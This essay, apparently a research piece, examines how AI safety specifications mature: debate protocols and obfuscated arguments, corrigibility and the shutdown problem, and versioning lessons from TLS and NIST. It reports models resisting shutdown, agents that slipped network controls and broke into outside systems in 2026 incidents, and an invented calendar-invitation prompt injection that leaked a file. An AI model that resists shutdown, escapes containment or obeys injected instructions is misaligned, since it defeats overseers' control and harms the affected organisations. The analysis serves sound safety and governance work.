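∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, her count for one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob says which half, and they repeat the process on that half. After 100 rounds, the judge only has to check whether a single number is prime.

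Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all such problems. They also ran a small experiment in which two programs debated which digit an image showed by revealing six of its pixels to a classifier. The classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the primes example, Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong, and he might have to count the primes himself to find out.

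In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests with human debaters and judges. They fixed several early problems by changing the rules. The new rules made both sides state explicit claims because dishonest debaters had been evasive. Some debaters made an ambiguous statement and chose its meaning later, so the rules for AI debaters let an opponent question a saved copy of the debater that has no access to the rest of the debate.

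Barnes and Christiano found no fix for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a false step that neither debater can locate. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it has no prime factors claims that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can prove that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without coming closer to factoring RSA-2048. To the judge, this looks much like a long honest argument, because almost every step is correct. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular example, but they found no way to tell honest and dishonest arguments apart on the physics questions in their tests.

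The 2018 theorem was still correct, but it assumed that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. No real debater does, so that condition had to change.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) changed the definition of debate so that the honest debater must run in polynomial time, while the dishonest one may compute for as long as it likes. If the right answer is "yes", an honest Alice must convince the judge with probability at least c, which is above one half, whatever Bob does. If it is "no", an honest Bob must keep a dishonest Alice's chance of doing so to at most s, which is below one half. The judge may consult people only a few times, ideally a fixed number however long the argument is. A person checking a contract drafted by an AI system might then read only a handful of sentences.

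This requires the honest debater to write out the whole argument in steps that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. Debaters could save work by splitting the argument into subclaims as they go and following only one branch, but then obfuscated arguments become possible again.

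### Probabilities instead of objections

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only states how probable each one is and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how wrong Bob turns out to be. The debate continues with that subclaim, and a person judges the last one.

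Suppose one of Alice's q subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each a 1/q probability of being false. Alice can't find a probability that is badly wrong, so she earns almost nothing.

The 2025 theorem guarantees an honest Alice's success only if she can answer every subclaim that comes up and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if changing the probabilities of its subclaims by less than ε changes the probability of its conclusion by less than ε/2. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims is not stable, because lowering each probability from 1 to 0.99 lowers the probability of the conclusion to 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Bob can defeat a dishonest Alice on average without either condition. If both conditions hold for nearly all questions and training reaches the right equilibrium, Alice answers correctly more than 1 − 4ε of the time, which is 96% for an ε of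 0.01.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's computing effort as comparable to Alice's, which is true only asymptotically. The size of Bob's program grows with 2^(2q), and q is at best on the order of 8/ε. With an ε of 0.01, q is around 800, so the factor is about 2^1600, ignoring constants that the theorem doesn't give. Koblitz and Menezes criticised cryptographic proofs for gaps of this kind. A revised version of the paper reworks the argument, and its acknowledgments credit Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with rejecting one author's incomplete understanding of earlier versions.

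The 2025 paper left open whether stability is necessary. Alice can make an argument stable by giving many independent pieces of evidence for each claim, but the protocol can't check that they are independent. The guarantee covered only the average over many questions, a limitation that Brown-Cohen and colleagues believed was unavoidable.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), including Brown-Cohen, removed it with a different protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves a guarantee that holds for every individual question. In its protocol, Bob wins immediately if Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument.

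Suppose Alice claims that most papers in a field support some conclusion, and lists two thirds of them as support. If most of them actually don't support it, at least a sixth of all the papers must be wrongly listed. That is a quarter of her list, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a false subclaim. If Alice instead lists 50 out of 99 papers, a single error would overturn her claim, and Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive.

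With three levels of such arguments, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, so about 300 debates are enough to catch it 99% of the time. If each step has 99 subclaims, checking every subclaim at the bottom level would take 99³, or about 970,000, judgements.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better on such arguments if it learns about human judgement only by asking people questions. This result covers all such protocols at once and identifies the assumption that would have to change, whereas ARC's breaker has to defeat proposals one family at a time. Arguments in which every step matters, such as mathematical proofs, remain out of reach. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had suggested that debaters could prove those parts in Lean.

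These theorems take the judge's answers as given, so they don't settle who should judge. Under the 2018 paper's plan, trained models would judge most debates to save people's time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) casts doubt on that plan because it found that debate helped human judges overcome mistaken prior beliefs but did not help weaker AI judges. A specification may also leave out a property it needs. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can be perfectly honest and still disclose information they shouldn't, which a proof that the right side wins would not reveal.

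### Accepting correction

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong introduced the term in a 2015 paper. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists their conditions for corrigibility. The agent should shut down when somebody presses a button, neither prevent nor cause the press, make sure any agents it builds are corrigible too, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

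These conditions conflict because an agent that wants to finish a task has a reason to disable the button, but if its designers reward it for being shut down, it may have a reason to get the button pressed. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites work by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish showing that unfinished tasks already lead some frontier language models to resist shutdown.

Soares and colleagues examined a proposal called utility indifference, which tries to balance the two incentives. Let U_N measure success at the ordinary goal and U_S success at shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the agent scores U_N. If somebody does, it scores U_S plus a compensation:

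compensation = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press]

E is the expected value under the agent's plan. After a press, the agent's expected score is E[U_S | press] plus the compensation, and this sum equals E[U_N | no press]. The agent expects the same score without a press, so it seems to have no reason to care about the button.

However, the expected score of the whole plan is now also E[U_N | no press], so the agent will prefer plans that score well in the cases where nobody presses the button. If a project has a 50% chance of success, worth 100 points, an ordinary plan scores 50. If the agent arranges for somebody to press the button whenever the project is about to fail, every case without a press is a success, and the plan scores 100. The project is no more likely to succeed, and the agent has broken the rule against causing a press.

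The designers could instead base the compensation on what would have happened in the same case if nobody had pressed the button. The trick then scores only 50. But this agent plans as if nobody will press the button. If it builds a second agent, and including the shutdown mechanism would lower its score by one point, it will leave the mechanism out and score 50 instead of 49. This breaks the condition about new agents. For the same reason, it won't give up any points to repair a broken button.

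After both counterexamples, researchers changed the agent's utility function but kept the list of conditions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) casts doubt on this whole approach. It considers agents that can switch themselves off for zero reward or tamper with their own reward to make it permanently high, and proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five of the 2015 criteria in every environment that allows these actions. The proof doesn't rule out designs that keep safety goals separate from the task reward.

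According to *Corrigibility Transformation*, Carey and Everitt in 2023 added the conditions that an agent should keep people informed enough to know when to request a shutdown, and that the shutdown itself should do no harm. Without these conditions, an agent could shut down when asked but hide every reason to ask, and a self-driving car could comply by stopping in the fast lane.

In 2024, Thornley narrowed the shutdown problem to agents that shut down on command and try neither to prevent nor to cause the command. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that Soares and colleagues had also wanted agents to avoid deception and to preserve and repair safety measures. Thornley's proposal, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes, is an agent with no preference between longer and shorter runs.

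*Revisiting the shutdown problem* changes the definition again. It replaces the button with any request to shut down, and applies the conditions only in specified circumstances. It also drops the rule against causing a request, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe ought to encourage people to stop it. This is a good reason, but without the rule, the definition no longer excludes an agent that gets itself shut down whenever its project is failing. Keeping the rule with an exception for catastrophes would handle both cases.

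### When a counterexample should count

Christiano defends worst-case reasoning in *My research methodology*. He rejects a proposal if he can tell any plausible story in which it leads to an AI system that deceives people and resists correction, or in which it is too inefficient to compete with unsafe methods. He argues that nobody knows how future models will work, and that thinking of one failure is much quicker than finding out how a method behaves in practice. He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25% to 50%.

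Christiano sets a low bar for "plausible", but he tests each story by adding detail. In one story, an AI system predicted the world by simulating it at the level of atoms. This was impossible because the simulation would have had to include the computer running it. Christiano dropped that version but found a similar story, with a less detailed simulation, that he thinks could happen.

*Extreme Security* argues that critics can defeat any proposal if they are allowed to assume anything. If somebody suggests inspecting an AI system's goals, the critic imagines a system that has modified itself to pass the inspection. If somebody suggests debate, the critic imagines two debaters who secretly cooperate. The essay compares this to fighting an "imaginary Evil Supervillain" who designed the system to pass every check. Developers choose how to train their systems, so they have some influence over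 what kind of system they get. The essay therefore asks critics to say which systems they expect and why, although it acknowledges that arguments about what training will produce are fragile.

One reply posted under the essay explains how an unsafe system could pass every check without any malicious intent. If developers discard every system that fails their checks, they keep the safe ones and the unsafe ones that happen to pass. Suppose that out of a million possible systems, one is safe and a hundred are unsafe but pass. Then about 99% of the systems that pass are unsafe. This is a good reason to take rare cases seriously, but it depends on how often systems are safe and how often unsafe ones pass, and nobody has measured either rate.

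Demski, in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, treats the builder and the breaker as partners. A useful counterexample targets the central idea of a proposal and rules out as many similar proposals as possible. The human simulator is a good example, because any feedback that fits the intended behaviour also fits a system that has learned to predict the feedback. If a breaker can find only a small technical flaw, the proposal is probably in good shape. A builder may claim only that a proposal will probably work, but must then state the assumption that makes the counterexample unlikely, and should consider whether many unlikely cases of the same kind add up to a serious risk.

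A commenter objected that this method can push researchers towards contorted schemes as they avoid one speculative danger after another. Whether ordinary training produces a system that models its own feedback depends on details that experiments could investigate. Demski replied that the builder can make this argument. That is true in Demski's version of the game, but in ARC's version the builder has to show that the case is inconsistent or implausible, not just improbable.

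Christiano compares his method to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how somebody might learn part of a secret. Definitions such as semantic security gradually replaced these stories and fixed the attacker's powers in advance. In the chosen-plaintext game, for example, an attack that assumes the attacker already has the key doesn't count, and anyone can check this against the rules. ARC's builder and breaker still argue during the game about what the breaker may assume. Debate researchers have moved closer to the cryptographic approach. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), for example, limits the time and number of queries available to a cheating debater.

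ARC fixes some rules in advance. To win, the breaker must describe a model that understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and has enough information to determine that the answer is wrong. These rules exclude trivial wins, such as describing a theft that the predictor did not predict.

Cryptographers can be generous to attackers because they have ciphers that withstand attack. The 2021 report had no proposal that withstood the breaker, so it couldn't show that its requirement was achievable. No scheme could meet the 2012 definition for SSH, but a long list of broken schemes would not have proved that. Christiano would count a clear explanation of why the worst case is hopeless as a second kind of success. The lower bound for debate shows how useful such a result can be.

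Until there is a proof either way, whether a counterexample counts should depend on what the developer claimed. Suppose a developer claims that any email assistant that passes certain tests is safe to use. A critic can refute this by describing an assistant that passes them all but starts leaking files on a particular date, however unlikely it is that anyone would train one. If the developer claims only that assistants trained in a certain way are safe once they pass, the critic must also explain how that training could produce such an assistant. The developer should record the counterexample next to the assumption that excludes it, so that people know what to reconsider if the assumption turns out to be false.

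## Publishing, numbering and withdrawing versions

A developer who writes each counterexample next to the assumption that excludes it has started a version record. Customers and regulators need that record too. If a company bought the email assistant because it passed a test last year, and the developer has since rewritten the specification, the company needs to know whether the result still applies.

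### What the record should hold

The record for each new version should give the old and new wording of every changed clause and the attack or argument that prompted the change. It should also say which claims made under the old text still hold, what happens to the systems approved under it, and who decided. Here is an invented entry for the attack through a calendar invitation.

| Entry | Version 2.0, replacing 1.3 |
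|---|---|
| Changed clause | Old: "The attacker can write emails to the user." New: "The attacker can write any text that reaches the assistant from outside the company." |
| Reason | A tester hid instructions in a calendar invitation and obtained a confidential file. The attack worked in 31 of 100 runs, and the limit is 1%. |
| Old claims | The 1% limit still holds for attacks by email. Nobody has tested shared documents. |
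| Approved systems | Assistant A may not read invitations or shared documents until it passes new tests. Assistant B reads only emails and keeps its approval. |
| Decision | The head of security proposed the change. The review board approved it by four votes to one. The dissenter wanted to switch Assistant A off. |

This version adds one power to the attacker and leaves the property and the bound alone. Every attacker the old text allowed is still allowed, so the best attack under the new text is at least as good as the best attack under the old one:

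best advantage under 2.0 ≥ best advantage under 1.3

The first number changes because a system that met version 1.3 may fail 2.0, although any system that meets 2.0 also meets 1.3. Software developers change the first number for much the same reason, to warn that programs written for the old version may stop working.

Removing a power from the assumed attacker also calls for a new major version. Old approvals stay valid, but new ones guarantee less than a reader of the old text would expect. In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to withstand, about a week before it first applied that standard to a model. It changed the policy's version number from 2.1 to 2.2, but under the rule suggested here the new version should have been 3.0.

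A wording fix changes no verdicts. If version 1.3 said "message" in one clause and "email" in another, and everybody understood both to mean email, the writers could correct this and call the result 1.4. They can check an edit by asking several people to judge the same recorded cases under both texts. If any verdict changes, the edit was more than a wording fix, even if it replaced only one word. For example, if the rule against sending outsiders "text" from confidential emails said "information" instead, an assistant that paraphrases those emails would go from passing to failing.

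The record for an AI system has to identify the model as well as the specification version, since a developer can retrain the model without changing the specification. An approval should name both, for example "the model of 3 March, under version 2.0".

### Two ways of running a standard

*Reactive and Proactive Standardisation of TLS* (Paterson and van der Merwe, 2016) compares two ways of producing versions of TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. Up to TLS 1.2, the working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) designed and released each version, then patched it after other people broke it. For TLS 1.3, the group invited researchers to analyse the drafts before release.

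The change came about because companies wanted a faster protocol and attacks on TLS 1.2 had piled up since its release in 2008. Van der Merwe's thesis, *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol*, calls these attacks a "deluge" and says they became increasingly practical.

Numbered drafts made the early analysis possible because they gave researchers a fixed text to attack and made clear which text each result applied to. Cremers, Horvat and colleagues modelled draft 10, together with a proposed extension, in a program that searches for attacks on protocols, and found a way to impersonate a client who proves their identity late in the connection. The working group could correct the design before anyone depended on it. For draft 21, Cremers and colleagues also published a copy of the specification annotated to show how they had modelled it. Readers can use such notes to check whether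 the model matches the protocol, which readers of the 2016 SSH proofs could not do for the packet counts.

Early analysis missed at least one attack. In 2019 Drucker and Gueron showed that a party using TLS 1.3 with a key agreed in advance could be tricked into connecting to itself. The proofs had not covered a party that acts as both client and server with the same key. The comparison between the two processes is also confounded, because by the time of TLS 1.3 researchers had better tools and took more interest in the protocol, and the designers removed many old features that had caused trouble. Still, the working group fixed at least one serious flaw with almost no work, whereas fixing the same flaw in TLS 1.2 would have meant patching servers around the world.

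Some users objected to what TLS 1.3 removed. TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS* reproduces an email exchange between Paterson and Andrew Kennedy, who worked for a financial industry group. TLS 1.3 drops a key-exchange method that lets anyone with the server's long-term key decrypt recorded traffic. This is a weakness if the key is stolen, but banks relied on it to monitor their own networks, and Kennedy's side warned that removing it might slow adoption. Gutmann's *TLS 1.2 Update for Long-term Support* (2017) proposed an updated TLS 1.2 for long-term use, but the proposal expired. A version record should include such objections, because the people who make them are likely to stay on the old version.

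Publishing a new version doesn't withdraw the old one. The IETF didn't formally deprecate TLS 1.0 and 1.1 until 2021, 22 years after publishing TLS 1.0 and ten years after Duong and Rizzo's attack on it. AI developers who run their models on their own servers can retire a version overnight, but they lose this advantage once they publish the weights.

### How NIST withdraws an algorithm

NIST tries to find attacks before anyone depends on an algorithm. HAWK was still a candidate when Claude found its weakness, so no bank or hospital had to replace anything. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* points out that AI could expose weak designs before they become standards.

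Withdrawing an algorithm already in use takes a long time. NIST reviews its cryptographic standards about every five years and can reaffirm, revise or withdraw each one. Its transition guidance also sets different rules for different uses of an algorithm. For example, US agencies have been barred from encrypting new data with Triple DES, an old blockcipher, since the end of 2023. They may still decrypt data already encrypted with it, which preserves access to their archives.

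SHA-1, a function that condenses a file into a short fingerprint, shows how long a withdrawal can take. In 2005, researchers found a theoretical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. NIST disallowed SHA-1 for most new digital signatures after 2013, and other researchers produced two such files in 2017. NIST plans to end the remaining uses by the end of 2030. The early restriction on signatures mattered most because a forger could use two matching files to exploit them.

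The record should also include who asked for each clause. In 2006 NIST standardised Dual EC, a random number generator that the National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted. A year later, two researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept the means to predict its output. NIST withdrew it only in 2014, after leaked documents led people to suspect that the NSA had done this. In slides on problems with standards bodies, Gutmann says that a TLS extension proposed in 2008 and 2009 enabled this backdoor in TLS. The extension made connections reveal more random data, which looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know about Dual EC. A reader who knew who wanted the generator and the extension would have had a reason to consider them together.

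### How AI developers revise their documents

Most large AI developers say they will revise their safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists periodic updates and procedures for making them among the features the policies share. The table sorts some prominent changes by what prompted them. It is a selection, so the proportions aren't a reliable guide to how common each cause is.

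| Document | Change | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | February 2025: more room to discuss controversial topics | The company's views on intellectual freedom |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | September 2025: a new threshold for harmful manipulation | The company's own research |
| Anthropic's constitution | January 2026: a long explanation of values replaced a list of principles | A belief that models generalise better from reasons |
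| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | February 2026: no more unilateral commitment to pause | Competition with other developers |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026: first published | New laws in California and the EU |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | August 2026: revision announced | A security incident and signs of stronger hacking ability in a new model |

Only the last change followed an incident. OpenAI first published the Preparedness Framework in December 2023 (Maundrill, 2026, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). Most of the text dates from that year, when many of the concerns were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging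 Face, which hosts AI models and data.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" dangerous capability, and also during development if the model reaches "Critical". The July incident happened during development and mainly involved a model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company will revise the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. That revision would change the specification's scope, so it warrants a new major version.

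Some incidents give no reason to change the text. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The Model Spec had included a rule against flattery since February. The model had broken this rule, but the rule needed no change, and neither did the definition that HAWK failed. The stress tests of written specifications, by contrast, revealed contradictions in OpenAI's rules that can be fixed only by changing the text.

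New laws prompted the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) presented as an account of how existing practices fit legal requirements, with the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises updates as its processes and the regulations change. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* adds that a formal review takes place at least once a year and that officers such as the general counsel can propose changes.

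Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Readers can see who decides, but everyone involved works for the company or sits on its board. Anybody could post an objection to a draft of TLS 1.3, and a developer could invite outside objections too by publishing its own drafts and answering the comments.

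### Anthropic drops a promise

The February 2026 change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of the version record because no attack prompted it. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. Version 3 dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

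Critics were not persuaded. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November 2026 called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision as evidence.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether a pause by one company does any good. Some evidence came the following summer, when OpenAI halted part of its training on its own for two weeks in August. It said that meeting its new security standards had caused great cost and delay. Anthropic did not pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and called a pause unnecessary as long as the measures in the report held.

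OpenAI's pause shows that a leading company can stop briefly and remain competitive. It provides little evidence about a year-long pause, where Anthropic's argument is stronger. Anthropic's position in August also depends on its measures holding, so the company should state which observations would show that they no longer do. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell when the argument against pausing no longer applies.

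Whoever is right about pausing, the record should say that the old claim no longer holds, because regulators and employees who relied on Anthropic's promise to stop can't do so now. Anthropic made the change because of an argument about competitors, and correctly gave it a new major version number.

### Systems approved under the old text

After an attack shows that a specification was wrong, someone has to decide what to do about everything approved under it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, faced this decision in summer 2026. It had given AI agents a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and some safety filters off, because real attackers would have the same freedom. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28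 July, contained the incident within about an hour, and published the report a week later.

The count is worth having. Ten in 122 is about 8%, so someone who had tried the challenge ten times beforehand would have had a chance of

(1 − 10/122)¹⁰ ≈ 43%

of seeing nothing wrong. (This treats the runs as independent and all the models as equally likely to misbehave, which is a simplification.)

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes it made before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of evaluations while they run, and a reassessment of how it designs the tests and their surroundings. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation work, though it said more remained to be done. It therefore treated the old approvals as suspended and restored them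 in stages, which seems right when the fault lies in rules that many tests share.

After the July incident, OpenAI similarly stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then examined each workload. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first. Safety and alignment research had priority. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had missed other runs that used tools. It estimated that monitoring would use roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

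A second incident followed on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in training, which was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and decided not to resume training the model. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) quotes the company as expecting to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

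### Which assumption failed

OpenAI could say quite precisely what had gone wrong in September because it had written down a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI's case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

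The agent disproved the assumption about the internet, but the one about monitoring held up. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the run. In August OpenAI had said that staff who could not rule out a false alarm about a critical security boundary within 30 minutes should pause the activity. If this alert belonged in that category, they missed the limit by about two hours. The safety case, at least as OpenAI summarised it, included a promise of detection but no time limit for the response.

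OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company now bars internet access when it trains its most advanced models. It also reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, announced on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Restoring approval after a fix evidently did not prove that the rest of the system was sound.

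In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out rules for three stages: research, use by staff and public release. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. This makes sense because a model runs in isolation during research, but once staff use it for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Approval for the research stage doesn't show that the model is safe with that access.

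Under the new rules, a central system stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI is working to bring the delay down to zero. The output also stops if the central system itself goes down. Engineers can test the 35-second limit, which makes it better than a promise to respond quickly. However, the limit doesn't cover the time people spend deciding whether to give the order. A fuller specification would limit the time from the first alert to the halt.

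OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before training resumed, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", since nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Even a rough safety case helps with revision, because it lists assumptions to check after an incident.

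People can still disagree about which item on the list to change. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report that many AI safety researchers saw the summer's incidents as a failure of alignment, since the agents did things nobody wanted, while security practitioners blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan mostly side with the practitioners. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and that additional money would do more good if spent on control than on alignment. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

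OpenAI's November rules fit this view for the research stage, where the company says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. The rules rely more on alignment later, when staff and customers need the model to have access to useful things. Containment alone can't prevent harm at those stages, so a record that listed only network faults would leave out the assumption that the model is aligned, which matters more with each stage.

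### Publishing attacks on systems in use

A version record should name the attack behind each change, but a full description can help other attackers. That risk was small in July 2026, when Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and on a weakened form of AES, because neither attack affected any production system.

In December, OpenAI and Anthropic faced a harder case because they had found weaknesses in cryptography in current use. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team in contact with the agency. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* (2026), the NSA also warned publicly of a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

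The companies answered with a joint statement on 5 December but did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the research and were withholding details of the methods. They urged everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and doesn't share the weaknesses. They also brought forward their own move by several years, to the first half of 2027.

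Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) accepts the need for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If others are likely to find the same weaknesses, a pause mainly delays the people who would warn the public. The argument is weaker if only two companies have models able to find them, because a short pause would then give users time to change their systems. Outsiders can't tell whether other companies have such models.

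The cryptographer Matthew Green had made a related point in July, quoted in Willison (2026). He argued that the world is replacing its public-key cryptography anyway, so there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking it. In the best case, failed attacks will give people real confidence in the replacements. That requires researchers to publish their results, including the failures. Anthropic published its results on lattice cryptography days before the joint statement.

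Withholding the method also makes a claim harder to check, especially if the attack, unlike the one on HAWK, is too slow to run. A machine-checked proof helps, but as Green notes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), experts still have to confirm that the theorem is stated correctly. If the attack is fast enough to run, the company could recover test keys generated by independent cryptographers and publish the result without revealing its method.

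The entry in the record can then be short. It should name the assumption that failed, the systems that depend on it, what users should install instead and by when, and who has checked the attack. It should also give a date for publishing the method or explaining a further delay, so that a temporary delay doesn't become permanent. OpenAI already has part of such a procedure for its own incidents. Any employee can nominate an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. When the weakness is in cryptography used worldwide, somebody outside the company should also have a say.

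## Judging whether a specification has matured

A specification is mature when its users have good evidence that new attacks will seldom require a rewrite. A regulator who wants to write a specification into law needs to know how often it will change, and the version record only covers past changes. Several kinds of evidence can help predict this, but each has misled people in the past.

### When separate definitions agree

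Semantic security and the two-message game look quite different, yet any cipher that meets one also meets the other. If one definition had accidentally left something out, it would be an odd coincidence for the other to leave out exactly the same thing.

In 1998 Bellare, Desai, Pointcheval and Rogaway worked out how the main definitions of public-key encryption relate. They considered two goals, hiding the message and preventing anyone from producing a related ciphertext, against three attackers: one who gets no decryptions, one who gets them only before seeing the challenge ciphertext, and one who also gets them afterwards. Against the strongest attacker the two goals are equivalent, so a designer who achieves one also achieves the other. Against weaker attackers the goals differ, and the designer has to choose the right one. ElGamal, for example, hides messages but lets anyone alter them.

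A newer example is garbled circuits, for which Rogaway and colleagues wrote two definitions of privacy. In the first, the attacker submits two functions, each with an input, that give the same output, then receives one of them in garbled form and guesses which it is. In the second, the attacker tries to tell a real garbling from a fake made by a program that is given only the output and whatever else a garbling may reveal, such as the circuit's size. Any scheme that meets the second definition also meets the first, and the converse holds under a modest extra condition.

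But equivalent definitions can share an omission. Neither semantic security nor the two-message game accounts for time, so proving them equivalent did not reveal Kocher's timing attack. An equivalence proof can even encourage an omission. In the usual game for authentication tags, the attacker obtains tags on chosen messages and tries to forge a new one. The game could also let the attacker submit tags and learn whether they are valid. Koblitz and Menezes report a proof that this extra power doesn't help a forger, so designers may be tempted to leave it out. But one practical attack measures how long the recipient takes to check a tag, and designers are unlikely to think of it if their game doesn't include checking tags.

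### How a definition fares in use

A definition that useful systems meet is at least achievable, unlike the 2012 definition for SSH. Rogaway reports that the CAESAR competition drew dozens of submissions designed to meet the nonce-based definition of authenticated encryption. But designers claimed that a dozen entries met OAE1, which has five faults. A definition may be easy to meet because it requires too little, so the number of systems that meet it is by itself weak evidence of maturity.

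Engineers usually combine components, so a guarantee should also hold for the combination. In the worst case, the failure probabilities add up. If a cipher fails with probability 2⁻¹²⁸ per use, a billion uses (about 2³⁰) bring the total to at most 2⁻⁹⁸, which is still negligible. If an AI agent may break a rule in 2% of its steps, the bound reaches 100% after 50 steps and guarantees nothing. A theorem also covers only the combinations it describes. Krawczyk's theorem about CBC encryption and authentication tags was correct, but it didn't cover the padding that TLS added.

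New attacks that fall within the attacker model are a good sign. Bleichenbacher's attack on SSL and the attack on HAWK that Anthropic published used only powers that existing definitions allowed, so users had to replace the systems but could keep the definitions. This evidence is weaker if researchers look only for attacks within the attacker model. Many papers on image classifiers, for example, kept to the agreed limit on pixel changes because the benchmark required it. Attacks on products in use are better evidence, since real attackers have no reason to keep to a definition.

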